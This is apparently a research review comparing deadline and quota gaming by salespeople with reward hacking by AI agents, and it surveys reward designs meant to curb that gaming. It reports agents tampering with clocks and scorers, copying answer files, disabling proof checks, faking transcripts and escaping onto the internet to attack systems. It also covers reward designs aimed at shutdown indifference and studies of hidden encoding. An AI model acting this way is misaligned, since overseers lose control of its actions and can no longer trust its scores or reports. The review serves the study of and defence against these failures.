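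Among puzzles with the same number of disks and attempts by the same model, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the answer contained this worry. Correct answers that contained it were 54% longer. The worry accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

These comparisons don't prove that the worry caused the failures. A model may express doubt because its attempt is already going badly, and the researchers didn't vary the token limit. Models that expressed worry overestimated the length of their answers by 24% on average, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the models made these estimates after answering, so the figures can't show that a mistaken forecast made them give up.

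Training can reduce the behavior. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small model on examples of reasoning that solved the puzzle without expressing worry. On puzzles with five disks, which the training examples didn't include, measured worry fell by more than half and correct answers rose from 23 to 25 out of 30. Training on all correct examples, including worried ones, lowered the score to 14. The behavior is therefore at least partly a habit that a model can learn from examples.

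Context anxiety is closer to a deadline effect than to a threshold effect, because it depends on how much room the model believes it has left in its context window. A model that stops early for this reason is like a salesperson who gives up because she thinks her quota is out of reach. The difference is that she may be right, whereas these models often had enough room to finish.

An agent can also make room in its context by replacing part of its history with a summary, which developers call *compaction*. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models decide when to compact while searching government documents to answer 90 questions. In some prompts, the researchers told the models to consider compaction only when their context was 85% full. The next table shows how full the context was at the first compaction, as a median across tasks.

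| Model | Context limit (tokens) | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% |

Early compaction can discard details that the model needs later. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 percentage points lower (about seven questions) without the instruction than under a standard system that compacted automatically at 80%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no similar loss. Early compaction also has benefits. At a limit of 32,000 tokens, Kimi processed 41% fewer tokens in total and scored slightly higher than under the standard system.

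Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer when it was warned that a 64,000-token limit was close, whereas the other models mostly made room and continued. This looks like the early finishing that people had noticed in Sonnet 4.5, although here the warning was accurate.

Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may explain some of this behavior. Kimi's developers penalized overly long runs during reinforcement learning, which could have taught the model to save tokens even when it had plenty. If so, a limit used in training affects how a model behaves under a different limit in use.

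### Agents that interfere with the clock or the score

Agents have sometimes tried to change a limit instead of working within it. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported this behavior in its AI Scientist system, which runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When some experiments hit a time limit, the system tried to change its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

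This is a deadline effect, since the system had no reason to change the limit until its work ran into it. It resembles backdating a contract, because both count work that missed the cutoff. But a single incident doesn't show how often the system would do this, or whether it would have behaved differently with a little more time.

In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had tampered with the timing in a task that asked it to make a program run faster. Time was part of the score, not a deadline, so the model had an incentive to make the program look as fast as possible, whether or not it was close to a pass mark. This is an example of reward hacking under general pressure to score well, and a linear reward for speed would create the same incentive.

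More capable agents have since gone further to improve their scores. Ozer and Nti describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test reached the public internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to improve their results. Investigators later found faked records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents had shown interest in altering their transcripts. This too looks like a response to general pressure to score well, since nothing in the account links the behavior to a deadline or to a score just short of a pass mark.

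## Reward designs that reduce gaming across time

Few designs deal with the problems of both thresholds and cutoffs, and some reduce one while making the other worse.

### Linear and graded rewards

Jensen argues that firms should remove every kink and jump from the formula that ties managers' pay to performance. He would let firms keep budgets for planning, as long as pay and promotion don't depend on meeting them.

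In one of his examples, managers shifted profit between years in both directions. In September, a maker of durable goods announced that its prices would rise by 10% on January 2, which gave customers a reason to order before the end of the year. By November the firm was clearly going to miss its bonus targets anyway, and management announced the largest quarterly loss in the firm's history, apparently "taking a bath" to make the next year's targets easier to reach. Under linear pay, moving profit between the two years would not have raised the managers' total pay.

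Targets also give managers a reason to understate what they can achieve. Their superiors then raise the targets to compensate, and nobody has reliable figures for planning. Linear pay removes the incentive to understate because pay no longer depends on the target.

However, some kinks in a pay schedule reward honest forecasts. Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 units. Her firm pays her 2 for each unit she forecasts, adds 1 for each unit she sells above the forecast and deducts 3 for each unit she falls short.

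| Forecast | Pay for the forecast | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 180 | +10 | 190 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 110 | 220 | −30 | 190 |

An honest forecast earns the salesperson the most, but the kink in her pay schedule at the forecast gives her a reason to shift sales between periods. If she has forecast 100 for each of two periods and is heading for sales of 94 and 108, pulling 6 units forward into the first period raises her total pay from 390 to 402. A firm that needs good forecasts may have to accept some of this shifting.

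Jensen believes that ending target-based pay could sometimes raise productivity by 50% to 100%, but he admits that the evidence on the costs of such pay is "not extensive". The drug company's switch from a bonus to a commission partly supports him. Sales rose and delayed orders became less common, but salespeople also neglected doctors.

When people neglect tasks that are hard to measure, economists' standard remedy is to pay less per unit for all the other tasks, so that people lose less by spending time on the neglected ones (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*). This remedy doesn't work in standard reinforcement learning, where halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer has to reward the neglected task or set a minimum for it instead.

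Rewarding a language model that writes code for each test it passes, instead of only when all tests pass, removes the large gain from passing the last test. But the one direct comparison of cheating under these two kinds of reward found no significant difference.

A graded reward can also encourage agents to hurry if training discounts later rewards. *ProCredit* (2026) notes that even a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward. At γ = 0.95, one such turn lowers the value of those rewards by 5%, and ten lower it by 40%. In the paper's experiments, discounting shortened agents' runs at all three levels of difficulty. Shorter runs are useful if the agent was wasting turns, but harmful if it would have used them to check its work. Setting γ to 1 removes the penalty for delay.

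### Shorter periods and rolling windows

If a firm keeps its thresholds, it can lower the stakes at each one by splitting the quota and the bonus across shorter periods. Suppose a salesperson's monthly sales are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 50. The firm could pay her a bonus of 1,200 for selling at least 1,200 units in a year, or 100 for each month in which she sells at least 100. Pulling a unit forward from the next period costs her 20. The table leaves out the effect of moved orders on the next period.

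| | Yearly quota | Monthly quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at stake each time | 1,200 | 100 |
| Largest shortfall worth filling | 60 units | 5 units |
| Chance of such a shortfall at each period end | 14% | 4% |
| Expected number of such shortfalls a year | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Expected units pulled forward a year | 4.0 | 1.2 |

With monthly quotas, she moves orders more than three times as often but moves less than a third as many units in total. The total falls because the bonus is divided across the months. If the firm paid 1,200 every month, she would have a strong incentive to move orders every month instead of once a year.

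Shorter periods can have other drawbacks. In the Swedish experiment with daily quotas, weaker salespeople sold more, but the strongest sold less and turned to cheaper products. The experiment measured sales and returned goods, so it doesn't show whether people shifted fewer orders between periods.

Another option is a rolling window. Each month, the firm could pay a bonus of 100 if sales over the past 12 months total at least 1,200. Moving a sale from February to January can still earn the salesperson a bonus in January, because the unit enters the total a month earlier. The unit also leaves the total a month earlier, but this won't count against her until the following January, by which time she may have left the firm. A rolling window also prolongs the effect of a very bad month, which can put the bonus out of reach for most of a year.

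A designer can shorten a learning agent's reward periods within an episode, but shortening the episode itself may increase gaming. In the Last Moment task, an agent earns 1 for jumping and then loses 1 at every later step, so a time-aware agent gains 1 per episode by jumping at the last step. Cutting episodes from 100 steps to 10 would let it do this ten times as often.

### Random and hidden endings

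An agent can only time a last-minute exploit if it knows when the end is coming. Suppose instead that after every step the episode continues with probability p and otherwise ends. The agent will receive the next reward with probability p, the one after that with probability p², and so on. If R₁ is the reward for the current step, the expected return is

$$E[G] = R_1 + pR_2 + p^2R_3 + \dots$$

This is the return from an endless episode with a discount factor of p. If training also discounts by γ, the combined factor is pγ.

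With no other discounting, the formula for a jump in the endless version of Last Moment therefore applies here too, with p in place of γ.

| Chance of continuing | Average length in steps | Value of jumping now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | +0.67 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | −8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −98 |

When p is above ½, the agent should never jump, even though every episode is finite and training includes no penalty for what happens after it ends.

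Random endings work less well if the later loss of reward is small or distant. If an agent gains 1 now and loses 1 at the next step, with no effect afterward, its expected gain is 1 − p, or 0.01 when the episode continues with probability p = 0.99. That gain is the same at every step, so it doesn't cause a late rush. A loss of 10 that comes 500 steps later reduces the expected return by only about 0.07, because the episode will probably have ended by then.

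The chance of continuing also has to stay constant. If the designer picks a length uniformly from 1 to 100 steps, an agent that reaches step 99 has at most one step left after it. Jumping at that point gains the agent 0.5 on average. Hiding a fixed ending works even less well, because the agent may be able to infer the time from the distance it has covered or the length of its own text.

A random ending doesn't remove a threshold either. A salesperson who is two sales short and knows the quarter could close tonight has a reason to rush today. She would have the same reason tomorrow, so the rush would spread over more days.

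Ederer and colleagues study a different kind of uncertainty, about which results will count. In their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, and only the agent knows which is easier. The firm wants balanced effort, but no linear pay plan that the agent knows in advance can get agents to work on both tasks regardless of which one they find easier. The firm can instead choose at random between two linear plans after the agent has done the work. It could pay, say, 3 per unit for task A and 1 for task B, or the reverse. An agent that produces 10 units of A then earns either 30 or 10, while one that produces 5 of each earns 20 either way.

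This works only if the agent dislikes risk enough to choose the certain 20. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open plan is better if the agent's risk aversion is too weak, if the agent has no private knowledge about the tasks or if the firm doesn't benefit enough from balance. A standard reinforcement-learning agent is risk-neutral, so it values both choices at 20 and would concentrate on the easier task if that let it produce slightly more. The case for opacity toward people therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary training. Random endings change the expected return, so they don't depend on risk aversion.

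### Charging for what follows the cutoff

A designer can also keep a fixed ending and make the agent's reward depend on the state it leaves behind. Bootstrapping at the cutoff does this in training, and it let the simulated runner learn to keep hopping instead of diving.

A firm could do something similar when a salesperson leaves. Suppose she earns 1 per order and her last day is March 31. Even under this linear plan, she gains from pulling April's orders forward, because she leaves before the April shortfall can reduce her commission. The firm could estimate how many orders her customers will place in April and pay her 1 for each. Pulling 6 orders forward would then add 6 to her March commission and take 6 off the final payment.

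The charge works well only if the estimate is accurate. If the firm notices only four of the missing orders, she still gains 2. She also has a new reason to make her customer list look better than it is, for example by recording doubtful prospects as nearly certain. A designer who adds an estimated final value to an agent's reward creates the same incentive, since the agent can learn to finish in states whose estimated value is too high.

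Running the environment for extra steps before scoring replaces the estimate with the real outcome. But if the agent keeps control during those steps and knows when they end, it can use the same exploit at the new ending. Suppose the designer adds ten steps to Last Moment and counts their rewards. If the agent can't make new jumps during those steps, jumping on the last ordinary step earns 1 − 10 = −9. If it can, it waits until the last extra step to jump and gains 1. A fixed policy should take over for the extra steps, or the agent should not know how many there will be.

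Firms can also delay pay, but a delay alone doesn't remove the incentive to shift sales. If a firm calculates a bonus from March sales and pays it a year later, rushing an order into March still raises the bonus. The final amount has to depend on what happens before the payment. Jensen describes managers who ship distributors more goods than the distributors can sell, expecting the excess to be returned the next year. A *clawback*, which recovers pay when the result behind it turns out to be false or temporary, would take back the bonus on those goods.

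Genuine orders placed early aren't returned, so this kind of clawback misses them. The firm could cover them by basing the bonus on the total for both periods. A salesperson heading for 94 and 108 would then have a total of 202 however she moved her orders between periods. In effect, this creates one longer pay period, and the stakes at its end may be higher.

### Progress bonuses

Designers often give an agent small bonuses for progress because the main reward comes too late to guide learning. Badly chosen bonuses cause reward hacking, as when the boat-racing agent circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this by giving each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and paying the agent for changes in it:

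$$F_t = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this form in 1999 and proved that such bonuses don't change which policy is best, subject to a condition on how episodes end. The reason becomes clear when the bonuses over an episode of T steps are added up, discounted as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

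Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Without discounting, an agent earns nothing by going in a circle. Of the two potentials that remain, only the last depends on what the agent does.

Suppose a delivery robot has five steps before a cutoff and γ is 1. It starts 10 squares from its destination, and the potential is 10 minus the straight-line distance. On the main road, it reaches a potential of 5 and could complete the delivery later for a reward of 20. On a dead-end road, it reaches a potential of 8, but a wall blocks the rest of the way.

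| Return after five steps | Main road | Dead end |
|---|---|---|
| With the progress bonuses alone | 5 | 8 |
| With the final potential set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| With bootstrapping at the cutoff | 20 | 0 |

With the bonuses alone, the robot does better by stopping in the dead end. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that this problem can change which policy is best in episodic tasks, and that setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode prevents it. The last bonus then cancels everything the agent gained from the earlier ones.

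The potential should be zero at a natural ending. At a cutoff, bootstrapping also makes the main road better than the dead end. With correct shaping, a state's value is its ordinary value minus its potential, so the main road is worth 5 + (20 − 5) = 20 and the dead end is worth 8 + (0 − 8) = 0.

Some designs have a nonzero final potential. In *STO-RL* (2026), which trains agents to reach a series of subgoals, the potential depends on the time used and the subgoals reached. Without discounting, a successful run with four subgoals ends with a potential of −0.125 if it uses half the time allowed and −0.25 if it uses all of it. Successful runs of the same length get the same return, but shorter ones get more. The potential therefore rewards finishing early as well as guiding learning, which may be what the designer wants.

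### Making an agent indifferent to length

If longer runs offer more reward, an agent has a reason to delay the ending, including by resisting people who want to shut it down. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward that removes this incentive.

The agent moves around a small grid and collects coins for a few steps. It can press a button that gives it more time. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs, and the reward for a coin in run number i is

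$$r = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

where c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m means that a longer run earns no more merely because it offers more coins. The number of available lengths is k, and a is how often the agent has already chosen this one. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ = 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. Choosing it again would multiply its reward by 0.59, while choosing the short run would multiply it by 1.69. Since the agent can't remember its choices, it can't alternate on purpose. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible within that length.

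In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks this way and tested them on new grids. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always picked one length. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness that is 0 for a fixed choice and 1 for an even split. They collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents.

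An updated version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Towards shutdownable agents*, tests two language models on choices that affect when they will be shut down. Suppose short and long runs are equally likely and score 2 and 10, for an average of 6. The model can raise the chance of a long run to 90%, which lowers the scores to 1 and 9 but raises the average to 8.2. A model that has no preference between lengths should refuse, because it would score lower at either length. After DReST training, the average probability of accepting such offers fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama model also became less likely to influence shutdown in control tests where doing so improved its score at every length.

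An agent that is indifferent to how long its run lasts can collect less. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can press a button to gain time for an extra coin. If the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 10, an ordinary agent collects 10 and a DReST agent averages 5.5. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. They respond that outside these grids an agent can rarely choose the length of its run for certain, and that in uncertain situations it should act as if it couldn't affect the length at all, instead of choosing at random. They haven't yet tested how useful such agents would be.

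DReST also leaves thresholds and last-minute exploits in place. Among runs of the same length, the agent still prefers the one with the most reward, so in Last Moment it would still jump on the final step.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In some reward hacks, an early action sets up a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive for these hacks by training each action only on its immediate reward. An overseer adds to that reward when an action seems likely to be useful later, so the agent still learns to plan. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing how it turned out.

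In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which even bad code could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't do this, and its score was close to the best possible without using nationality.

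A third test, Camera Dropbox, has a longer sequence of steps. The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. It can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the original project's results for neural networks and adds a test in which the overseer is a learned model.

| Training | Blocked the camera for reward | Did the intended task |
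|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer didn't cheat, but it rarely did the task either. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have had time to learn either behavior. The result doesn't show that a learned overseer would stay safe with full training.

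MONA's success depends heavily on how the overseer forms its judgment. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan test on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to encode nationality in a hidden form that the copy could use. Approval then depended on results again, which restored the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

MONA can't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as special-casing the tests. It has the same weakness when an agent can take a reward early. In Last Moment, a short-sighted agent will jump at once unless the overseer foresees the later costs and subtracts more than 1. MONA is therefore better at stopping an agent from setting up a later gain than at stopping it from taking a quick gain that has later costs.

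Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to lower performance, since the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

### Protecting the clock and the scorer

All these designs depend on the agent being unable to change the records that determine its reward. If it can move the deadline or edit its score, even a linear reward gives it a reason to do so.

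*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as processing data and speeding up a program. The models could access some of the files used for scoring, as is the case in many public tests of agents. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain entries, but it found a file containing the answers and copied them instead.

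Thaman then tried four protections, separately and together.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Changing file names or adding a code to intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Checking that the model carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Removing unnecessary files | 4.1% |
| Running the scorer outside the model's workspace, with strict checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models completed 82.8% of tasks with all four protections and 83.2% without any, and chance could easily explain the difference. In the speed tasks, only times measured by the scorer counted, so a model gained nothing by reporting a false time. The 6.5% baseline is less certain than it looks, because the simple average of the rates Thaman reports for the 13 models is about 4.6%.

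The protections removed opportunities to cheat without changing the models, so they aren't evidence that the models became less inclined to cheat. Exploits were also more common when honest work was harder. On harder versions of the tasks, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and two Claude models that had not cheated on the easier versions did so in 1% to 2% of runs. Thaman expects fixed protections to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

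Even a separate scorer can reward the wrong thing. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The scorer ran separately and rebuilt the whole project, but the agent's submission contained a setting that turned off part of the check. In another task, an agent downloaded the hidden answers from the internet and submitted them in the right format. Zheng and colleagues compared six common ways of isolating an agent, none of which fixed weak success criteria or scorers that give credit when they fail to run properly.

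Firms have the same problem with sales records. Jensen describes how managers at the Korean unit of the software company Lernout & Hauspie passed bank loans through third parties so that customers appeared to have paid for invented sales. Checking for payment should otherwise expose such sales. Investigators found that 70% of the unit's reported sales of nearly $160 million over ten months were fictitious. One executive earned $25 million in sales bonuses before the company fired him.

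### The designs compared

| Design | Problem it removes | Problem it leaves or creates | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or graded reward | Extra gain from reaching a threshold | Neglected tasks; exploits at a cutoff | People: moderate for less shifting. Agents: weak for less cheating |
| Shorter pay periods with smaller bonuses | Large gains at a single period end | More frequent small shifts; lower sales by strong performers | People: one field experiment on sales, calculation for timing. Agents: calculation |
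| Rolling window | Large gains at a single period end | Delayed cost of early sales; long effects of a bad month | Calculation |
| Random ending with a constant chance of continuing | Exploits timed for the last step | Thresholds; costs that arrive much later | Mathematical result |
| Hiding which results will count | Concentration on the easier task | Risk for the agent; no effect on a risk-neutral one | Economic model |
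| Bootstrapping at the cutoff | Disregard for what comes after it | Errors in the estimated value | Agents: strong in simulated tasks |
| Running on before scoring | Costs hidden just after the cutoff | A new last step if the agent keeps control | Mathematical result |
| Deferred pay with clawback | Gains from false or temporary results | Genuine orders moved early | Reasoning from incentives |
| Potential-based progress bonuses | Repeated rewards for the same progress | Payment for where the agent stops, unless the ending is handled correctly | Mathematical proof |
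| DReST | Preference for longer or shorter runs | Thresholds and last-step exploits; lost performance | Agents: moderate, in small tests |
| MONA | Preparing a reward hack over several steps | One-step hacks; dependence on the overseer | Agents: moderate, in three test settings |
| Protected clock and scorer | Tampering and access to answers | Weak success criteria; new exploits | Agents: strong for the models and tasks tested |

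## How far evidence about people carries over to learning agents

A salesperson just short of a bonus rushes orders because the pay plan rewards it. A learning agent with the same payoff should therefore learn to do the same, even though it doesn't need money.

This argument assumes that the agent's situation matches the salesperson's in other ways. She can pull orders forward from the next quarter, she knows her sales total and the date, and she can read her pay plan to see what earns her money. She also has motives that the plan leaves out.

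### Agents without a next quarter

Agents that start afresh after each episode have no later output to pull forward, so their data will not show the dip that human records would lead us to expect after a period ends. These agents can still cause damage that falls outside the episode, as the diving runner does, but the human records do not help us predict it.

Resets can make a linear reward cause more rushing than a quota, reversing their ranking. Suppose moving an order from April to March costs 0.2 and a linear plan pays 1 per order. A salesperson who will still be working in April loses 0.2 by moving an order, because she would have earned the 1 anyway. An agent that resets at the end of March gains 0.8 for every order it can rush, whatever its total. Under a quota, the same agent would rush orders only if they could bring it up to the target.

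Resets also remove a reason to hold back effort. The contact lens salespeople whom Misra and Nair studied had that reason, because they faced higher quotas after good quarters. When an agent's target returns to the same level in every episode, doing well in one episode doesn't raise the target in the next.

If one episode contains several pay periods, an agent can shift effort or income from one period to another. *The AI Economist* (2020), from researchers at Salesforce, describes a game in which four trained agents gathered materials, traded and built houses over ten tax periods per episode. The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered their tax under schedules with lower rates on higher income. For example, if the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins in a period and 10% above that, an agent that earns 100 in each of two periods owes 80 in tax, while one that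 earns 0 and then 200 owes 50.

Theory predicts the same bunching under an accelerating commission, and nobody had shown the agents how to do it. The evidence is mainly one example episode, though, and incomes might also have varied for other reasons, such as the supply of materials. A later paper with the same title, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), again reports tax gaming.

The researchers also paid people to play a modified version that displayed the time left in each tax period. People behaved quite differently from the agents. For example, they often blocked each other's access to materials, partly because this version had no trading. The researchers mainly compared total income and equality, so their results don't show whether people also alternated their incomes.

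Language-model agents can be on either side of this divide. An agent that answers a single request and then stops has no next period. If an agent instead keeps notes between sessions and works with the same customers, it can improve its current results at the expense of later ones, so the human evidence on shifted orders applies to it more directly.

### What the agent can see

Salespeople usually know their totals and the date. An agent that can't see its running total or the time left in the episode will probably change its behavior less sharply near a threshold, even if it exploits the reward just as much overall.

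This affects trained agents whose inputs leave out the accumulated reward, and prompted models that can't keep track of time. It also affects coding models that submit a program without seeing any test results, because they can't tell when they are close to passing. A model that can run the tests can detect that it has passed nine out of ten and write a special case for the tenth.

### Finding the exploit

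Although a person can spot a loophole by reading the pay plan, a training algorithm can reinforce only what the agent has already tried. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained a small language model on math problems and used other language models to judge its answers. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

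For each worthless answer, they calculated its *exposure*, the number of times per training step that the model would write it and get rewarded:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

An exploit's exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of answers per step (256 in this study), p is the share of answers in which the model uses the exploit before training, and a is the chance that the judge accepts it. An exploit that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that the model uses only once in 1,000 answers, has an exposure of about 0.2. One that the judge accepts 30% of the time and the model uses in 3% of answers has an exposure of about 2.3, so the model should find it first during training.

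In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first exploit to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6 of them. But the original model almost never wrote answers that used an exploit (19 of 174,760), and without help it found no exploit within 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues had to add the exploits to its earlier training examples. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where honest successes are rare.

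Learning agents have to find tricks by exploring, so we should predict less gaming from them, especially with tricks that work only near a threshold. Suppose 5% of a model's programs pass nine of ten tests, and the model writes a special case for the last test in 1% of those, or 0.05% of all its programs. If it also tries to replace the scoring function in 1% of all programs, and this always works, training will reward that hack 20 times as often. The agent could therefore come to rely on a general exploit before it learns anything specific to the threshold.

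A prompted language model doesn't have to discover a trick through rewards if its training text already described it. A language model that is further trained with rewards falls between this case and an agent that learns only from rewards, because its earlier training determines which tricks it tries. Lyu and colleagues cite work in which making about 1% of the examples in a model's earlier training hacking examples was enough to bring the behavior back during reinforcement learning.

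### Motives that agents lack

People relax after reaching a quota partly because work is tiring. A trained agent has no reason to relax unless its reward penalizes effort, for example through a deduction for each step or token.

Many people also dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, which can make falling just short of a goal especially unpleasant. This might help explain why the Chinese shop teams aimed for thresholds that paid no lump sum. A standard agent trained on the same commission should not bunch its results at those thresholds. Because it is risk-neutral, it should also gamble more readily than a cautious person.

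Conscience works in the other direction, because it holds people back from false reports. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving people and language models the same written instructions. In one task, the agent reported ten die rolls, and higher reports earned more money. In the other, it declared income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

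People and models both nearly always obeyed requests to be honest. When told to cheat fully, such as by reporting a six every time, people complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, although refusing cost them money. The models complied in about 95% of cases in the die task and 60% in the tax task. They followed these requests even when the writer had meant them for a person.

The four models in this experiment, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and a clear ban at the end of the prompt greatly reduced their cheating. The experiment also measured obedience to a request rather than the effect of a reward. It still suggests that human rates of false reporting can underestimate the rates for agents.

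People's scruples may also restrain them less when they delegate. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A manager who would never backdate a contract might still give an agent a target that leads it to backdate one.

Fear of losing their careers also restrains people, since a salesperson caught falsifying orders could lose her job. Ozer and Nti looked for a similar effect by telling some coding agents that a human auditor would review every file change. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of its attempts without this notice and 75% with it, while Kimi K3's rate fell from 95% to 43%. Three other models that cheated barely changed, and the planned test, which pooled the models, found no significant effect after correction for multiple tests.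 The response therefore seems to depend on the model.

### Imitation of people

Language models learned from human writing, so they may act like salespeople without responding to any reward. This can make the predicted effect more or less likely to appear, depending on which behavior the prompt evokes. Agents that learn from scratch in a simulation don't have this problem.

Ozer and Nti gave seven models written dilemmas about taking a shortcut at work. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. When prompted to assume human-like impulses such as stress and fear, they chose it in 64 of 700. Their answers also predicted their actual behavior poorly. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of its coding attempts.

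Promising models money, by contrast, seems to have no effect on their performance. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. The models got 68.1% of answers right when the prompt said there was no pay and 68.6% when it offered $0.50 per correct answer. Telling them to act as human participants made no difference either.

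Many models can reason at greater or lesser length, so Belotti and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model has no effort to adjust. They also compared prompts only on accuracy, and each task was a separate request, so fatigue could not build up. Their result still helps to distinguish the effects of pay from those of targets. A promised payment gives a model nothing it can use, while a sales target changes what the user has asked for. This may be why harder targets had such large effects in Ling and colleagues' simulated businesses.

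Agents may behave much like people without learning the way people do. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), 110 people each made 100 choices between the same options, and their chance of a bonus rose linearly with their points. Language models showed similar biases on these tasks but learned differently from their results. None of these comparisons included a quota or a pay period, and the two kinds of learning might lead to different results under those conditions.

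### The dispute over principal-agent models

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the economics of *principals*, who delegate work, and *agents*, who do it, can help people design rewards. No contract covers every situation, because the people who write it can't think of everything and some things are too hard to measure or enforce. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, so designers should expect a faulty reward and plan for it, as economists do with contracts.

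They acknowledge that a human worker comes to the job with her own goals, while an AI system's goals are chosen by its designer. But they argue that a conflict appears as soon as the reward differs from what the designer wanted, because the agent then does well by its own measure and leaves the designer worse off.

People also follow unwritten rules that fill gaps in their contracts. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in her path. She walks around it because she knows that breaking it would bring blame, a bill or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Human pay records therefore show how a payment rule works alongside these unwritten rules, and the same payment rule may work worse for an agent that doesn't have them.

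Language models complicate this example because their training data includes a great deal of text about vases and blame. In Ling and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.4 never paid less than the minimum wage, even with an impossible cost target. But recognizing a rule doesn't always stop a model from breaking it. Most of the coding agents that cheated in Ozer and Nti's study had recognized the conflict with their instructions.

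Unwritten motives also help explain why weakening an incentive can keep people, but not learning agents, from neglecting other tasks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the advice to pay teachers a fixed salary if rewarding test scores would distract them from teaching skills that are harder to measure. This works because many teachers want to teach well anyway, a motive that a learning agent lacks.

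Carlier and Davidson (2020) are more cautious. Their *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* responds to the economist Robin Hanson's argument, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that fears of AI systems gaming their way to power don't fit what economists know about agents. They object that a small change in a principal-agent model's assumptions can reverse its conclusion. Oyer's case for quotas, for example, fails once a salesperson can gamble freely.

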